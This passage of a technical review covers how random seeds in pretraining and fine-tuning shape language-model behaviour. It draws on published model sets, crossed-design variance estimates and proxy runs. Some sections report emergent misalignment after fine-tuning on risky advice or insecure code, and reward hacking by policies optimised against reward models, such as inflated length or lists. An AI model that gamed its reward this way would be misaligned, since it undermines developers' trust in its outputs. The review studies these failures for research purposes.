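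Whether a barrier appears may also depend on the task. Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*, trained LoRA adapters for three models with 8 to 9 billion weights, using the same tasks in English and in other languages. They then tested mixtures of each English adapter and its counterpart in another language. They found almost no barriers on questions about a passage or on judging whether one sentence implies another. They report that the mathematics adapters were mostly disconnected, but this is based on four pairs. In two pairs, accuracy dipped between the adapters. In the other two, accuracy rose steadily from the English adapter to its counterpart, which they also count as disconnected because the English adapter did worse. The adapters in each pair had different training data, so the results don't show what changing only the seed would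 do.

In the test closest to a developer's problem, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*) fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice. They looked for a solution that fit the training data equally well without emergent misalignment, meaning bad behavior on unrelated questions. They tried different learning-rate schedules, including cyclic ones like those of snapshot ensembles, and searched for pairs of runs in which the one with the lower training loss was also better aligned. The differences were small and shrank as they tested with more questions, so changing the schedule did not produce a clearly better candidate. They could not tell whether all the runs had reached the same minimum or several different ones that all led to misalignment.

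## Published sets of models pretrained several times

Fine-tuned copies of a model and its retrained final layers all share one pretraining run. Published sets of independently pretrained models let anyone measure how much repeated runs of the same procedure differ.

### What the sets contain

For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained the smaller version of BERT 25 times, changing only the seed. Each run took about 4.5 days on 16 of Google's TPU chips, or 1,728 chip-hours, so the whole set took about 43,000 chip-hours. They also published 28 checkpoints from earlier in training for each of five runs.

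Unlike BERT, which fills in missing words, current chatbots predict the next token. The best-known repeated runs of next-token models are in *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). *PolyPythias* added nine new runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million weights, making ten models of each size with the originals. The 45 new runs produced about 7,000 checkpoints. By the rule of thumb for training compute, they would cost about $25,000 at $2 per GPU-hour and 25 percent utilization.

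Ai2, a nonprofit institute that publishes open language models, has released larger sets. For *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson, Tai and colleagues trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 text collections, 14 sizes and three seeds. They wanted to compare training data, so at most sizes they stopped the runs with the second and third seeds after a quarter of the training. Only the largest size, with 1 billion weights, has three complete runs on each collection. *Signal and Noise* (2025) adds 20 models with 1 billion weights. Ten differ in their starting weights and ten in the order of their data, so researchers can study the two causes of variation separately.

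An older set from Stanford's Mistral project has five seeds of GPT-2 at each of two sizes. One of the larger models has a known fault, so *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) left its seed out of the analysis.

The table lists the coverage each set would give for a behavior that 5 percent of runs have.

| Set | Weights per model | Complete runs of one procedure | Coverage |
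|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | 110 million | 25 | 72% |
| PolyPythias | 14 to 410 million | 10 at each size | 40% |
| *Signal and Noise* | 1 billion | 10 for each source of randomness | 40% |
| Mistral GPT-2 | 124 and 355 million | 5 at each size, one of them faulty | 19 to 23% |
| DataDecide | 1 billion | 3 on each text collection | 14% |

According to van der Wal and colleagues, Madaan and colleagues trained ten copies of Llama-2-7B in larger runs of 210 billion tokens each, but had not released the models. By the same formula, each run would cost about $20,000.

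### Gender bias in 25 versions of BERT

A test of gender bias gives the clearest evidence that pretraining seeds matter for a particular behavior. A coreference system works out which person a pronoun refers to. Sellam and colleagues built five of these systems on each of their 25 models by freezing BERT and training a small two-layer network on its features. They tested the systems on Winogender, a set of sentences about 60 occupations with male, female and neutral pronouns. The bias score is the correlation between a system's tendency to link an occupation with one gender and the gender balance of that occupation in the United States. A score of 0 means the two are unrelated.

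Accuracy was 62.6 percent and varied by only 1.2 points across pretraining seeds, but the bias score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7.

Some of that range comes from training the small network. To see how much, the team averaged the five scores for each pretrained model, and these averages varied by ±0.11. They then averaged random groups of five scores, regardless of pretrained model, and these averages varied by only ±0.05. Both sets of averages would vary equally if pretraining made no difference. Even allowing for rounding, these figures imply that the pretraining seed accounts for at least two thirds of the variance. By the formula for the effective number of candidates, any number of small networks trained on one frozen BERT would then be equivalent to at most 1.5 independent candidates.

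As a further check, the team trained 25 coreference systems on each of five pretrained models. One model averaged 0.57 and another 0.37 (p = 0.009). The team chose the first because it stood out from the other four, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests.

A developer could use this variation by picking the best of 25 pretrained models, which would be expected to score about 0.22 below the mean if the averages follow a bell curve. The team also trained each model for another 50,000 steps on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns, which lowered the average score by 0.16. Choosing a seed could therefore help as much as changing the data, provided the ranking held up on other occupations. Changing the data takes far less compute, though, because it works on most pretrained models and doesn't require pretraining 25 of them.

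### Separating the seed from the test

With 25 models and only 60 occupations, both the choice of seeds and the choice of test items make an average uncertain. Sellam and colleagues designed the Multi-Bootstrap to account for both:

1. Draw 25 models at random from the 25, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw the same number of test items as in the original test, also with replacement.
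3. Average the scores of the drawn models on the drawn items.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The spread of the averages shows how uncertain the original average is.

If each pretrained model has several fine-tuned versions, the method first averages over those. To compare two treatments of the same pretrained models, it uses the same draws for both, so variation common to both cancels out. The p-value is the share of draws in which the difference has the wrong sign.

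Another 25 models, pretrained entirely on the text with swapped pronouns, had an average bias score of 0.19, against 0.26 for the models that saw such text only at the end. Redrawing only the models gave a p-value of 0.005 for this difference, redrawing only the occupations gave 0.053, and redrawing both gave 0.132. Because there were few occupations, a researcher who redrew only the models would have been far too confident that full pretraining on the altered text was better.

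The Multi-Bootstrap estimates how a training procedure performs on average, which a developer needs to know before starting a new run. A developer choosing between two finished candidates needs to resample only the test items, because the candidates are fixed.

### Steady training and two bad runs

Pretraining in PolyPythias mostly went the same way with different seeds. At each size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests rose at about the same steps and ended at about the same level. Yet models with similar scores often chose different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each new run's answers with the original run's on two science tests and found a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Some of this disagreement is probably useless to a developer, since small models guess at questions they can't answer, and models trained with different seeds guess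 differently.

Their gender bias scores also varied widely between seeds, which they attribute more to small, unreliable tests than to real differences between models. The MultiBERTs result is stronger evidence because it comes from training the coreference systems repeatedly and includes a check on the choice of occupations.

Two of the ten runs with 410 million weights failed. Their loss spiked during training, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. None of the 40 smaller models did this. With only ten runs, the true failure rate at that size could be anywhere from 3 to 56 percent.

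To find out when the two bad runs began to go wrong, the team described each checkpoint by statistics of its weights, such as their average size and variance. They then fitted a hidden Markov model to sort the checkpoints into five states using these statistics. Healthy runs went through the states in order, while the two bad runs entered one of the states too early and later returned to an earlier one. The first signs appeared long before the test scores fell. But predicting the final score reliably took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so stopping a bad run then would save only 16 percent of its compute.

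Bad runs like these make a set of models look more varied without adding a model worth choosing, as failed fine-tuning runs did for BERT. Researchers who use a published set to estimate useful variety should therefore check for bad runs first.

### How runs grow apart and together again

Fehlauer and colleagues took five independent PolyPythias runs of each size and measured the KL divergence between their next-token predictions throughout training. The divergence went through four phases instead of falling steadily.

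| Training steps | Difference between seeds | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | barely changes | almost nothing, as all tokens still get similar probabilities |
| 16 to 256 | falls sharply | how common each token is, whatever the context |
| 256 to 2,000 | rises sharply | how to use the context |
| 2,000 to the end | falls slowly in larger models | how to make better use of earlier text in the same passage |

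The loss fell throughout, so during the third phase the models were all getting better at predicting text while becoming less alike. This is possible because each was improving in a different way. The phase was over after 1.4 percent of training, which fits the finding that branches lose much of their diversity when they split late from a shared run.

The smallest models hardly converged in the last phase and ended training about as far apart as they had started. The team suggests that a model may need a certain size to learn stable predictions.

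Agreement between the runs also depended on the word. The runs agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, the trained models differed more than the untrained ones had. Untrained models differ little because they all give nearly equal probabilities to every token. Frequent tokens make up much of any text, which is another reason averages over ordinary text can hide differences between seeds.

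The team found a similar pattern on BLiMP, the grammar test, and saw the last two phases in MultiBERTs, which has no checkpoints early enough to show the first two. The main measurements used only 4,662 tokens of English text. One of the five 410-million-weight runs was one of the two bad runs, so models of that size from good runs may be more alike than the results suggest.

Disagreement seems to shrink slowly with size. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted the relation

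disagreement ∝ N^(−γ)

to several public model families, including Pythia and DataDecide, where N is the number of weights. They found values of γ from 0.118 to 0.200, so ten times as many weights would reduce disagreement by only 24 to 37 percent. If that trend continued from 410 million weights to the 405 billion of Llama 3.1-405B, between a quarter and 44 percent of the disagreement would remain. This is a very long extrapolation, and some of the families compare models that differ in more than their seeds.

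In the DataDecide models tested, disagreement was greater on chess games, sheet music in text form, chemical formulas and computer-checkable proofs than on ordinary web text. In the Pythia models, disagreement shrank more slowly with model size on hard-to-predict tokens. A developer is therefore more likely to find differences between large candidates on unusual or difficult inputs.

### What several runs know together

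Combining independent runs helps only if they learn different things. *Pre-training under infinite compute* tested whether it helps a developer with plenty of compute but only 200 million tokens of text. The researchers trained several models with different seeds and averaged the models' scores for each possible next token.

A single model with 300 million weights had a loss of 3.57. The researchers estimated from the trend across sizes that a single model of any size could not get below 3.43 on this text. Adding more models of 300 million weights would bring the loss down to 3.34, and three were enough to get below 3.43. Five models together averaged 63.0 percent on three multiple-choice tests, compared with 58.5 percent for one.

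The losses of individual runs had a standard deviation of only 0.008, but combining many runs lowered the loss by about 0.23. Runs with nearly equal losses can therefore have learned quite different information. One explanation, cited in the study from earlier theoretical work, is that several features of the data can each give the right answer. A single model tends to learn only one of these features, and the seed helps determine which one.

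The study also compared five models that differed only in their starting weights with five that differed only in data order, the two main sources of randomness. The standard deviation in loss was 0.0076 across the first group and 0.0072 across the second. Changing either one alone produced most of the benefit of combining models, and changing data order produced more than changing starting weights.

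These gains may be larger than those in ordinary pretraining, because the models saw the same text up to 16 times. Repetition gives each model more chances to fit accidental patterns, which averaging cancels out. However, the disagreement that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured in public models equals the reduction in loss from combining them, so the benefit isn't limited to cases where data is scarce.

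Combining models takes more compute per answer, since each model has to run. To avoid this, the researchers trained one new 300-million-weight model on a mixture of the original text and text generated by eight other models. Its loss was 3.36, which kept 83 percent of the improvement from combining the eight. This method produces a single deployable model, but it is a poor substitute for choosing when only one candidate behaves well. A model trained on the output of all eight would probably pick up the behavior of the other seven too.

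### What the sets can and can't tell a developer

The evidence suggests that independent runs are much alike on average text and in overall scores but can still differ considerably in particular behaviors. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, for example, three runs of a model with 3 billion weights had average benchmark scores within 0.5 points of one another, while their BLiMP scores spanned 1.6 points.

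The gap is wider in MultiBERTs, where models pretrained from different seeds and then fine-tuned on MNLI gave the same answer on 90 percent of ordinary sentence pairs but only 82 percent of the HANS pairs on which a shortcut fails. Accuracy on those HANS pairs varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed.

Large variation in a published set can also be partly due to chance. Magnusson and colleagues report a standard deviation between seeds of up to 2 points for some text collections. Each estimate comes from only three runs, so the highest of the 25 is likely to be too high. If the true standard deviation were 1 point for every collection, the highest estimate would typically be about 1.9.

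The sets provide little direct evidence about frontier models. Llama 3.1-405B has about 400 times as many weights as the largest models in the table. Researchers who measure seed variation in their own experiments also tend to use small models. *ReScraper* (2026), which compares ways of cleaning web text, repeated its pretraining only at its smallest size, 400 million weights, because of the compute required. At that size, the worst of five models trained on its own text beat the best of five trained on a rival method's text, so the seed mattered less than the data. That result doesn't show whether the seed would also matter less in a model a thousand times larger.

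Small models also can't show variation in abilities they don't have. On four of the eight multiple-choice tests in PolyPythias, models of every size did no better than guessing. None of the models in MultiBERTs or PolyPythias has been post-trained, so comparing them as published can't show how much the seed affects a chatbot's refusals.

A developer who needs a small text classifier can use the MultiBERTs models as candidates for deployment. Fine-tuning all 25 independently pretrained models would take about 125 GPU-hours, or $250, if each takes the 5 hours that Juneja and colleagues needed for BERT. All the models in the table are far too weak to deploy as chatbots, but a chatbot developer could use them to test a method of choosing among candidates before paying for repeated training runs of a larger model.

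## Whether pretraining or fine-tuning decides how a model generalizes

What a cheap pool of fine-tuned candidates is worth depends on whether pretraining or fine-tuning settles the behavior the developer cares about.

### The crossed design

To separate the two influences, researchers use a crossed design. They pretrain the same model with several seeds, fine-tune each result with several more, and test every combination. The score of pretrained model i after fine-tuning run j is

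scoreᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where μ is the overall average, aᵢ the effect of the pretraining seed, and eᵢⱼ whatever the fine-tuning seed adds. The share of the variance that comes from pretraining is

ρ = Var(a) ÷ (Var(a) + Var(e))

This is the same ρ as in the formula for the effective number of candidates. Suppose we fine-tune two pretrained models twice each and get scores of 20, 24, 40 and 44. If one model scored 20 and 24 and the other 40 and 44, pretraining explains nearly all the variation. Pretraining explains none of it if one model scored 20 and 44 and the other 24 and 40, because their averages are equal.

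Papers often report an F statistic instead of ρ. With m fine-tuning runs per pretrained model, F is m times the variance of the pretrained models' average scores, divided by the average variance among runs from the same pretrained model. It converts to ρ by

ρ ≈ (F − 1) ÷ (F − 1 + m)

The number of pretraining seeds limits the precision of any estimate of pretraining's share of the variance in scores. If the estimated share is one half and scores are normally distributed, ten pretrained models with ten fine-tuning runs each give a 95 percent interval from 0.28 to 0.79. With the same total of 100 runs split evenly across five pretrained models, the interval is 0.24 to 0.90. Random error from a finite test set adds to the differences between fine-tuning runs, so it makes pretraining's share look smaller than it is.

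### 278 models of one small world

The most detailed evidence comes from Yang and Park's 278 small models of a world of cities. The pretraining data consisted of statements such as the distance between two cities and never gave a city's coordinates, so the models had to learn the map from those statements. In the fine-tuning task on angles, an answer within 10 degrees counted as correct.

On questions that mixed cities from the Americas with cities from elsewhere, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.06, and always answering with the most common angle gives 0.10. Models whose pretraining never related the two groups of cities reached at most 0.20. Yang and Park therefore count only scores above 0.205 as real generalization. They sorted the models into four tiers by score with one fixed fine-tuning seed, then fine-tuned seven of the models again with 14 seeds each.

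| Tier | Score that defines it | Models | Models fine-tuned again | Range over 14 seeds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super | 0.40 or more | 3 | 1 | 0.34 to 0.45 |
| Good | 0.30 to 0.40 | 12 | 1 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Boundary | 0.205 to 0.30 | 47 | 3 | 0.09 to 0.35 |
| Bad | 0.205 or less | 216 | 2 | 0.05 to 0.10 |

In these seven models, the pretraining seed accounted for 89.9 percent of the variance. That share is higher than in a typical pool because Yang and Park picked the seven to cover all the tiers. In a random sample of 43 pretrained models, each fine-tuned with ten seeds, the share was 73.6 percent. The standard deviation was 0.036 between pretrained models and 0.021 between fine-tuning runs of the same model.

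Pretraining was the dominant influence on how the models generalized, except for the three boundary models. In 14 attempts, each of these reached 0.30, enough to count as good, at least once and fell below 0.205 at least once. One had a median of only 0.13, so it was probably placed in the boundary tier because of a lucky first run.

Yang and Park tested whether lucky starting weights or a lucky data order can be reused. They took ten seeds and pretrained a model with every combination of their starting weights and data orders. A seed's original score did not predict how well its starting weights did with other data orders, or how well its data order did with other starting weights. The two best new combinations scored 0.36 and 0.35, each beating both of the seeds it came from. They ran each combination only once, but the result suggests that good luck in pretraining can't be carried over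 to another run.

### Finding the good models before fine-tuning

The correlation between pretraining loss and final score was −0.41, so loss explained only 17 percent of the variation in scores. The correlation was too weak to pick out the models in the top two tiers.

Small differences in loss did not cause the variation either. For 266 of the models, Yang and Park fine-tuned from the checkpoint where the loss first reached 0.960. The scores still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45, and they correlated at 0.84 with the scores from the final checkpoints. The models' ranking was therefore largely settled by that point, even though their losses were the same.

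A linear probe found more of the good models than the loss did. Yang and Park gave each pretrained model questions from the fine-tuning task, took its internal state at the point where the answer should begin, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the angle from that state. The 27 models with the best probe scores included seven of the 15 good ones, compared with two among the 27 with the lowest loss. Seven is far more than chance would give, but the samples are too small to establish that the probe beats the loss. A developer who fine-tuned only the 27 models with the best probe scores would still miss eight good ones.

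General descriptions of the internal map, such as how many dimensions it used, were nearly useless, with correlations of at most 0.16. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) similarly found that, for BERT models that differed in their pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, standard measures of the distance between two models' representations correlated only weakly with how differently the models did on stress tests.

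Better screening saves little money if it happens only after pretraining. The matched-loss experiment suggests that screening earlier could save more, because some runs reached the matched loss after only 35 percent of their training steps. A developer could fine-tune an intermediate checkpoint from each pretraining run, test it, and stop the runs whose checkpoints do poorly.

### Copying a model's map and copying its answers

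The correlations don't prove that the internal map causes good generalization, so Yang and Park changed the map directly in a separate version of the experiment. They fed each city's true coordinates into the model's internal states, and accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, accuracy stayed at 0.17.

They then tried to move a good map from one model to another by representation distillation. This trains the recipient to match the internal states of a teacher model, here at the fifth of six layers, by adding the loss

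L = ‖h(recipient) − h(teacher)‖²

where h is the list of numbers that the layer produces. The extra loss stays on during fine-tuning. Two bad models that had scored 0.10 and 0.07 rose to 0.28 and 0.27 with a teacher from the super tier.

Yang and Park trained the same two models to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on the pretraining text, but this did not help. The KL divergence from the teacher fell by more than half, yet both models scored 0.07 after fine-tuning. Two pretrained models can therefore give nearly the same outputs on ordinary text and still respond very differently to the same fine-tuning.

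Part of the test also applies to real language models. Yang and Park fine-tuned the ten public runs each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M on invented facts about which city each person lives in and which country each city is in. They then tested the models on the countries of people for whom the training text had never combined the two facts. Scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.54 for the larger, where chance is 0.05. Distillation from a strong run raised the weakest small model's score from 0.22 to 0.40, while distillation from the model's own earlier states raised it to 0.26. Distillation from a strong run also worked on two of the larger models, but only when applied to deep layers.

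The Pythia results use a single fine-tuning seed, so they can't show how much of the range across runs comes from pretraining and how much from fine-tuning. Two of the ten larger runs went wrong during pretraining, which may account for some of the spread at that size.

### What this would mean for a pool of candidates

If ρ is 0.736, ten fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model are worth

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.736) = 1.3

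independent candidates, and no number of runs can be worth more than 1 ÷ 0.736 = 1.36.

The loss is smaller for a developer who wants to pick the best candidate. The standard deviation of scores among fine-tuning runs of one pretrained model is √(1 − 0.736), or about half, of the full standard deviation across all runs. The best of ten such runs is expected to score 0.79 full standard deviations above that model's average. This is nearly as good as the best of three independent pretraining runs (0.85), but only half as good as the best of ten (1.54).

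These calculations for the best candidate assume a bell curve, but Yang and Park's scores are heavily skewed. A bell curve with the measured spread and 78 percent of its scores below 0.205 would put about one model in 800 above 0.30, while the actual proportion was one in 19. The coverage formula doesn't assume a bell curve, so the earlier figure of 54 pretraining runs for 95 percent coverage still holds.

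Retrying the boundary models could reduce that number considerably. Suppose every boundary model has a 1 in 14 chance of reaching 0.30 in each fine-tuning run, and bad models never reach it. With 14 fine-tuning runs per pretrained model, 17 pretrained models would give 95 percent coverage. At Llama 3.1-405B prices, this would cut the cost from $4.6 billion to $1.4 billion, nearly all of it still for pretraining. The estimate depends on only three boundary models in an artificial world of cities, so the rates could be very different for a chatbot, but it shows why a mixed pool can be better than either extreme.

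### Reward models that share a pretraining run

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used a crossed design with larger models in *Helping or Herding?*, a study of reward models. They pretrained T5 five times at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion weights, and fine-tuned each pretrained model with five seeds on each of three tasks. This gave 25 reward models per size for each task. Each pretraining seed also changed which part of the text collection the model saw.

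The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out data. For the largest size, the standard deviation was at most 0.8 points on every task. The models differed more when each had to choose the best of many responses. On summaries of Reddit posts, pairs of the largest reward models picked the same summary out of 64 in 43 percent of cases if they shared their pretraining and in 26 percent if they didn't.

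A reward model tends to overrate the response it ranks first, because an error in its favor helps a response win. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore had other reward models score the same winners. For the largest models, the winning summaries averaged 2.88 from the model that chose them, 2.63 from models with the same pretraining, and 2.35 from models with different pretraining. The drop is smaller for models with the same pretraining because they share some of the error.

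These figures allow a rough estimate of ρ. Suppose each score is the sum of a part common to all the reward models, a part due to the pretraining seed and a part due to the fine-tuning seed, and that all three follow bell curves. Then

ρ ≈ (same pretraining − different pretraining) ÷ (own score − different pretraining)

For the largest summary models, this is (2.63 − 2.35) ÷ (2.88 − 2.35) = 0.53. The same calculation for the other sizes, and for a task in which the reward model judges an assistant's helpfulness, gives:

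| Weights | Summaries | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 770 million | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| 3 billion | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Pretraining's share falls as models get larger in both tasks. The trend could be partly chance, since there were only five pretrained models at each size. The gap between models with the same pretraining and models with different pretraining was also still clear at 3 billion weights. If the trend is real, fine-tuning seeds would be a better source of variety in large models than Yang and Park's results with tiny models suggest.

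Eisenstein and colleagues wanted variety to prevent reward hacking, in which a language model learns to produce responses that score well without being good. They chose among responses by the average score of five reward models. They then used a larger reward model to judge how often the chosen response was better than an ordinary one from the same language model.

| Reward model used (3 billion weights) | Summaries | Helpfulness |
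|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Average of five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Average of five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Varying only the fine-tuning seed gave less than half of the available gain on summaries but about 70 percent of it on helpfulness, where the estimated ρ is lower. When the team used the scores to train the language model by reinforcement learning, reward hacking was clearest with single reward models and rarest with averages over pretraining seeds.

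Some errors remained even when the pretraining seeds differed. Reinforcement learning roughly doubled the length of the summaries, whichever reward model the team used. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, the language model learned to write short summaries with few numbers, and all five reward models rewarded this. A flaw common to five pretraining seeds may come from the fine-tuning data or from something else that the runs share. But five is a small sample. Even if a flaw appears in all five seeds, up to 45 percent of seeds overall could avoid it.

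One of the errors varied more across reward models. On the helpfulness task, about 8 percent of answers in the preference data were written as lists, but the share rose to about half with three of the five reward models and also with their average. Averaging therefore reproduced the error of the majority. A developer who knew to test for lists might have done better by choosing one of the other two models.

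### Biases and values that survive fine-tuning

Itzhak and colleagues compared cognitive biases between fine-tuning seeds. They also swapped the instruction data of their two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each model on both datasets with three seeds per dataset. This produced 12 models, each with a list of bias scores.

Models with the same pretraining had more similar lists than models with the same instruction data. The silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and around 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.104 for models grouped by pretraining and 0.028 for models grouped by instruction data. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. But 0.104 is a low score, so pretraining left much of the variation unexplained.

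Reward models also inherit preferences from the models they start as. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and from Google's open Gemma models on identical preference data. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma versions did, while the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships higher. This gap narrowed with more data and largely closed at around 100,000 preference pairs, but reward models based on Qwen still differed from both the others at that point.

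Both studies compare model families that differ in architecture and training text as well as seed. They are good evidence that fine-tuning leaves many of a pretrained model's biases in place, but they don't show that pretraining OLMo again with a new seed would give it different biases. A developer who wants different biases may use less compute by starting from another published model than by pretraining the same one again.

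### When the fine-tuning seed matters more

Other results suggest that fine-tuning matters more. McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models shared one pretraining run, yet their scores on HANS varied widely. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, the seed noticeably changed how harmful a small Llama model became, although fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case.

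The two bodies of evidence are compatible if ρ depends on the behavior. The best evidence that it does comes from the 100 models that D'Amour and colleagues made by fine-tuning five pretrained BERT models with 20 seeds each. They published an F statistic for each test, which the conversion formula turns into a share. The last two columns give the maximum number of independent candidates that any number of fine-tuning runs could equal, and the spread within one pretrained model as a fraction of the full spread.

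| Test of the fine-tuned BERT models | Share due to pretraining | Most independent candidates | Spread within one pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence relations, ordinary pairs | 3% | 29 | 0.98 |
| Sentence relations, HANS | 16% | 6.1 | 0.91 |
| Pronouns, reliance on gender stereotypes | 26% | 3.9 | 0.86 |
| Sentence similarity, reliance on gender stereotypes | 30% | 3.3 | 0.84 |
| Sentence relations, spelling errors | 55% | 1.8 | 0.67 |
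| Pronouns, ordinary accuracy | 71% | 1.4 | 0.54 |

On HANS, most of the variation arose in fine-tuning, which fits McCoy and colleagues' result. With spelling errors, more than half of the variation among the same fine-tuned models came from pretraining, possibly because a model learns to cope with misspelled words during pretraining but picks up the shortcut of relying on word overlap from the fine-tuning data. With only five pretrained models, the estimates of pretraining's share are very uncertain, and the share for HANS could be anywhere from about 3 to 67 percent.

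The importance of pretraining can also depend on the difficulty of the task. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes small models in an artificial world that learned bad behavior in fine-tuning. The pretraining data mix affected how far the behavior spread when it was learned from a hard task, but made little difference with an easy one. The experiment varied the pretraining data but not the seed.

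The findings can also be reconciled if the effect of the fine-tuning seed depends on how close pretraining leaves a model to the point where a behavior appears. The seed can decide the outcome for boundary models, which are close to that point, but hardly matters for models far from it. Results from much larger models look similar. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each. Two models developed emergent misalignment with both seeds, three with only one, and the other seven with neither.

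This resemblance is suggestive at best. The three inconsistent models moved in the same direction with both seeds, but with one seed the effect either narrowly missed statistical significance or was too small to detect. The same seed gave the larger effect in all five affected models. This would happen by chance one time in 16, but it could also mean that this seed's order of examples was more harmful regardless of the model.

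Within a single model, pretraining seems to influence which questions the model answers harmfully after narrow fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues used the model's internal activity on each question before fine-tuning to predict how harmless its answer would be afterwards. The predictions explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation between questions. The fine-tuning data accounts for some of the rest.

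A developer with only one pretrained model can't measure ρ, but can judge from a few fine-tuning runs whether more are worth trying. In Yang and Park's experiment, each boundary model's scores spanned at least 0.17 over 14 seeds, while each bad model's spanned 0.05 or less. If the first several runs all score low and close together, the money is probably better spent on a different pretrained model than on another fine-tuning seed.

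## Predicting a large model from many small runs

A developer that has enough compute for only one large pretraining run can still do hundreds of proxy runs, which are small training runs that help predict the results of a large one. AI companies spend more compute on experiments, including proxy runs, than on their final runs.

Proxy runs could help with three different predictions. Suppose a recipe r fixes the data, architecture and settings, and a model with N weights trained with seed s gets the score

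score = μ_N(r) + e_N(r, s)

where μ is the recipe's average over all seeds and e is the deviation of the individual run.

- The average effect of a training choice, such as adding mathematical text, is the difference between μ with the change and μ without it.
- The ranking of several choices depends only on the order of their averages.
- The spread across seeds is how much e varies, including how often a run shows a desired behavior.

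The average effect and the ranking help a developer pick a recipe before the single large run. Only the spread helps predict what a pool of large candidates would contain, and researchers have studied it least.

### How changes in the data carry over to larger models

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether a change in training data affects small and large language models alike. They trained models with 40 million to 760 million weights on each of ten datasets. Six datasets each came from a single source, such as Wikipedia, and the other four came from methods that pick out useful text. They measured every model's loss on six test sets and, for each test set, calculated how closely the small models' losses tracked the largest model's across the ten training datasets.

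The amount of training text grew in proportion to the number of weights, so compute grew with the square of the number of weights. A model with 57 million weights is 1/13 the size of the largest one but takes only about 1/175 of the compute to train. At that size, the losses generally still correlated strongly with the largest model's. At 40 million weights and 1/370 of the compute, the correlation stayed high on four test sets but weakened on TriviaQA and on SQuAD, a set of questions about given passages.

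Some proxies predicted the large model well on multiple-choice tests where the proxies scored no better than guessing. This is possible because a small rise in the probability of the right answer lowers the loss long before that answer becomes the model's first choice.

The ten datasets differed greatly, which makes their effects easier to predict than those of two versions of the same web text. Proxies were less reliable for the finer task of choosing individual texts to train the largest model. Their benefit began to shrink once the proxy's compute fell to a quarter of the large model's, although the chosen texts still beat random ones. Khaddaj and colleagues trained only one model per size and dataset, so their results do not show how much the random seed matters.

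### Picking the better of two datasets

Magnusson and colleagues built the DataDecide models to measure how often small experiments lead to the right choice of data. They call a text collection the true winner of a pair if its three models with 1 billion weights score higher on average. Then

decision accuracy = pairs in which the small models pick the true winner ÷ all pairs

The 25 collections form 300 pairs. Ranking the collections by the results of models with 150 million weights correctly predicted which collection in a pair would give the better large model about 80 percent of the time, leaving about 60 pairs wrong. Guessing would get half of them right. Each small run takes about 2 percent of the compute of a large one.

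A more elaborate method fits a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from compute. It uses models of several sizes for each collection and has two steps:

L(C) = A ÷ C^α + E

accuracy(L) = a ÷ (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The first equation predicts the loss L from the compute C, and the second converts the loss to accuracy. The other letters are constants fitted to the small runs. In principle, this method can predict that one collection will overtake another at a larger size, which a ranking at one size can't do. But none of the eight versions that the team tried led to better decisions than the simple ranking for the same compute.

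Some wrong choices come from variation between seeds rather than from model size. Suppose one recipe is 1 point better than another on average, and the standard deviation between seeds is also 1 point. Comparing one run of each will pick the worse recipe 24 percent of the time. With four runs of each, that falls to 8 percent.

How the small models are scored also matters. Magnusson and colleagues replaced the models' accuracy with the probability they gave to the correct answer. On five benchmarks, this gave a decision accuracy above 80 percent with 0.01 percent of the large model's compute. Two of the five were programming tests on which the small models' accuracy had been almost useless for prediction. The change did not help on two mathematics benchmarks.

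*Signal and Noise* predicts which benchmarks will work by dividing the spread of scores among the 25 collections by the fluctuation in each small model's scores over its last five checkpoints. This ratio explained 63 percent of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks, while neither quantity alone was a good predictor. A developer could compute the same ratio for a stress test before relying on it in proxy runs.

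Ai2 used proxies in this way to choose the proportions of different kinds of text for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the method: train a set of small models on different mixtures, fit a formula that predicts performance from the proportions, and solve for the best mixture. Proxies with 15 million or more weights ranked mixtures much as models with 1 billion weights did, with a rank correlation above 0.89. The correlation fell to 0.73 for proxies with 1 million weights.

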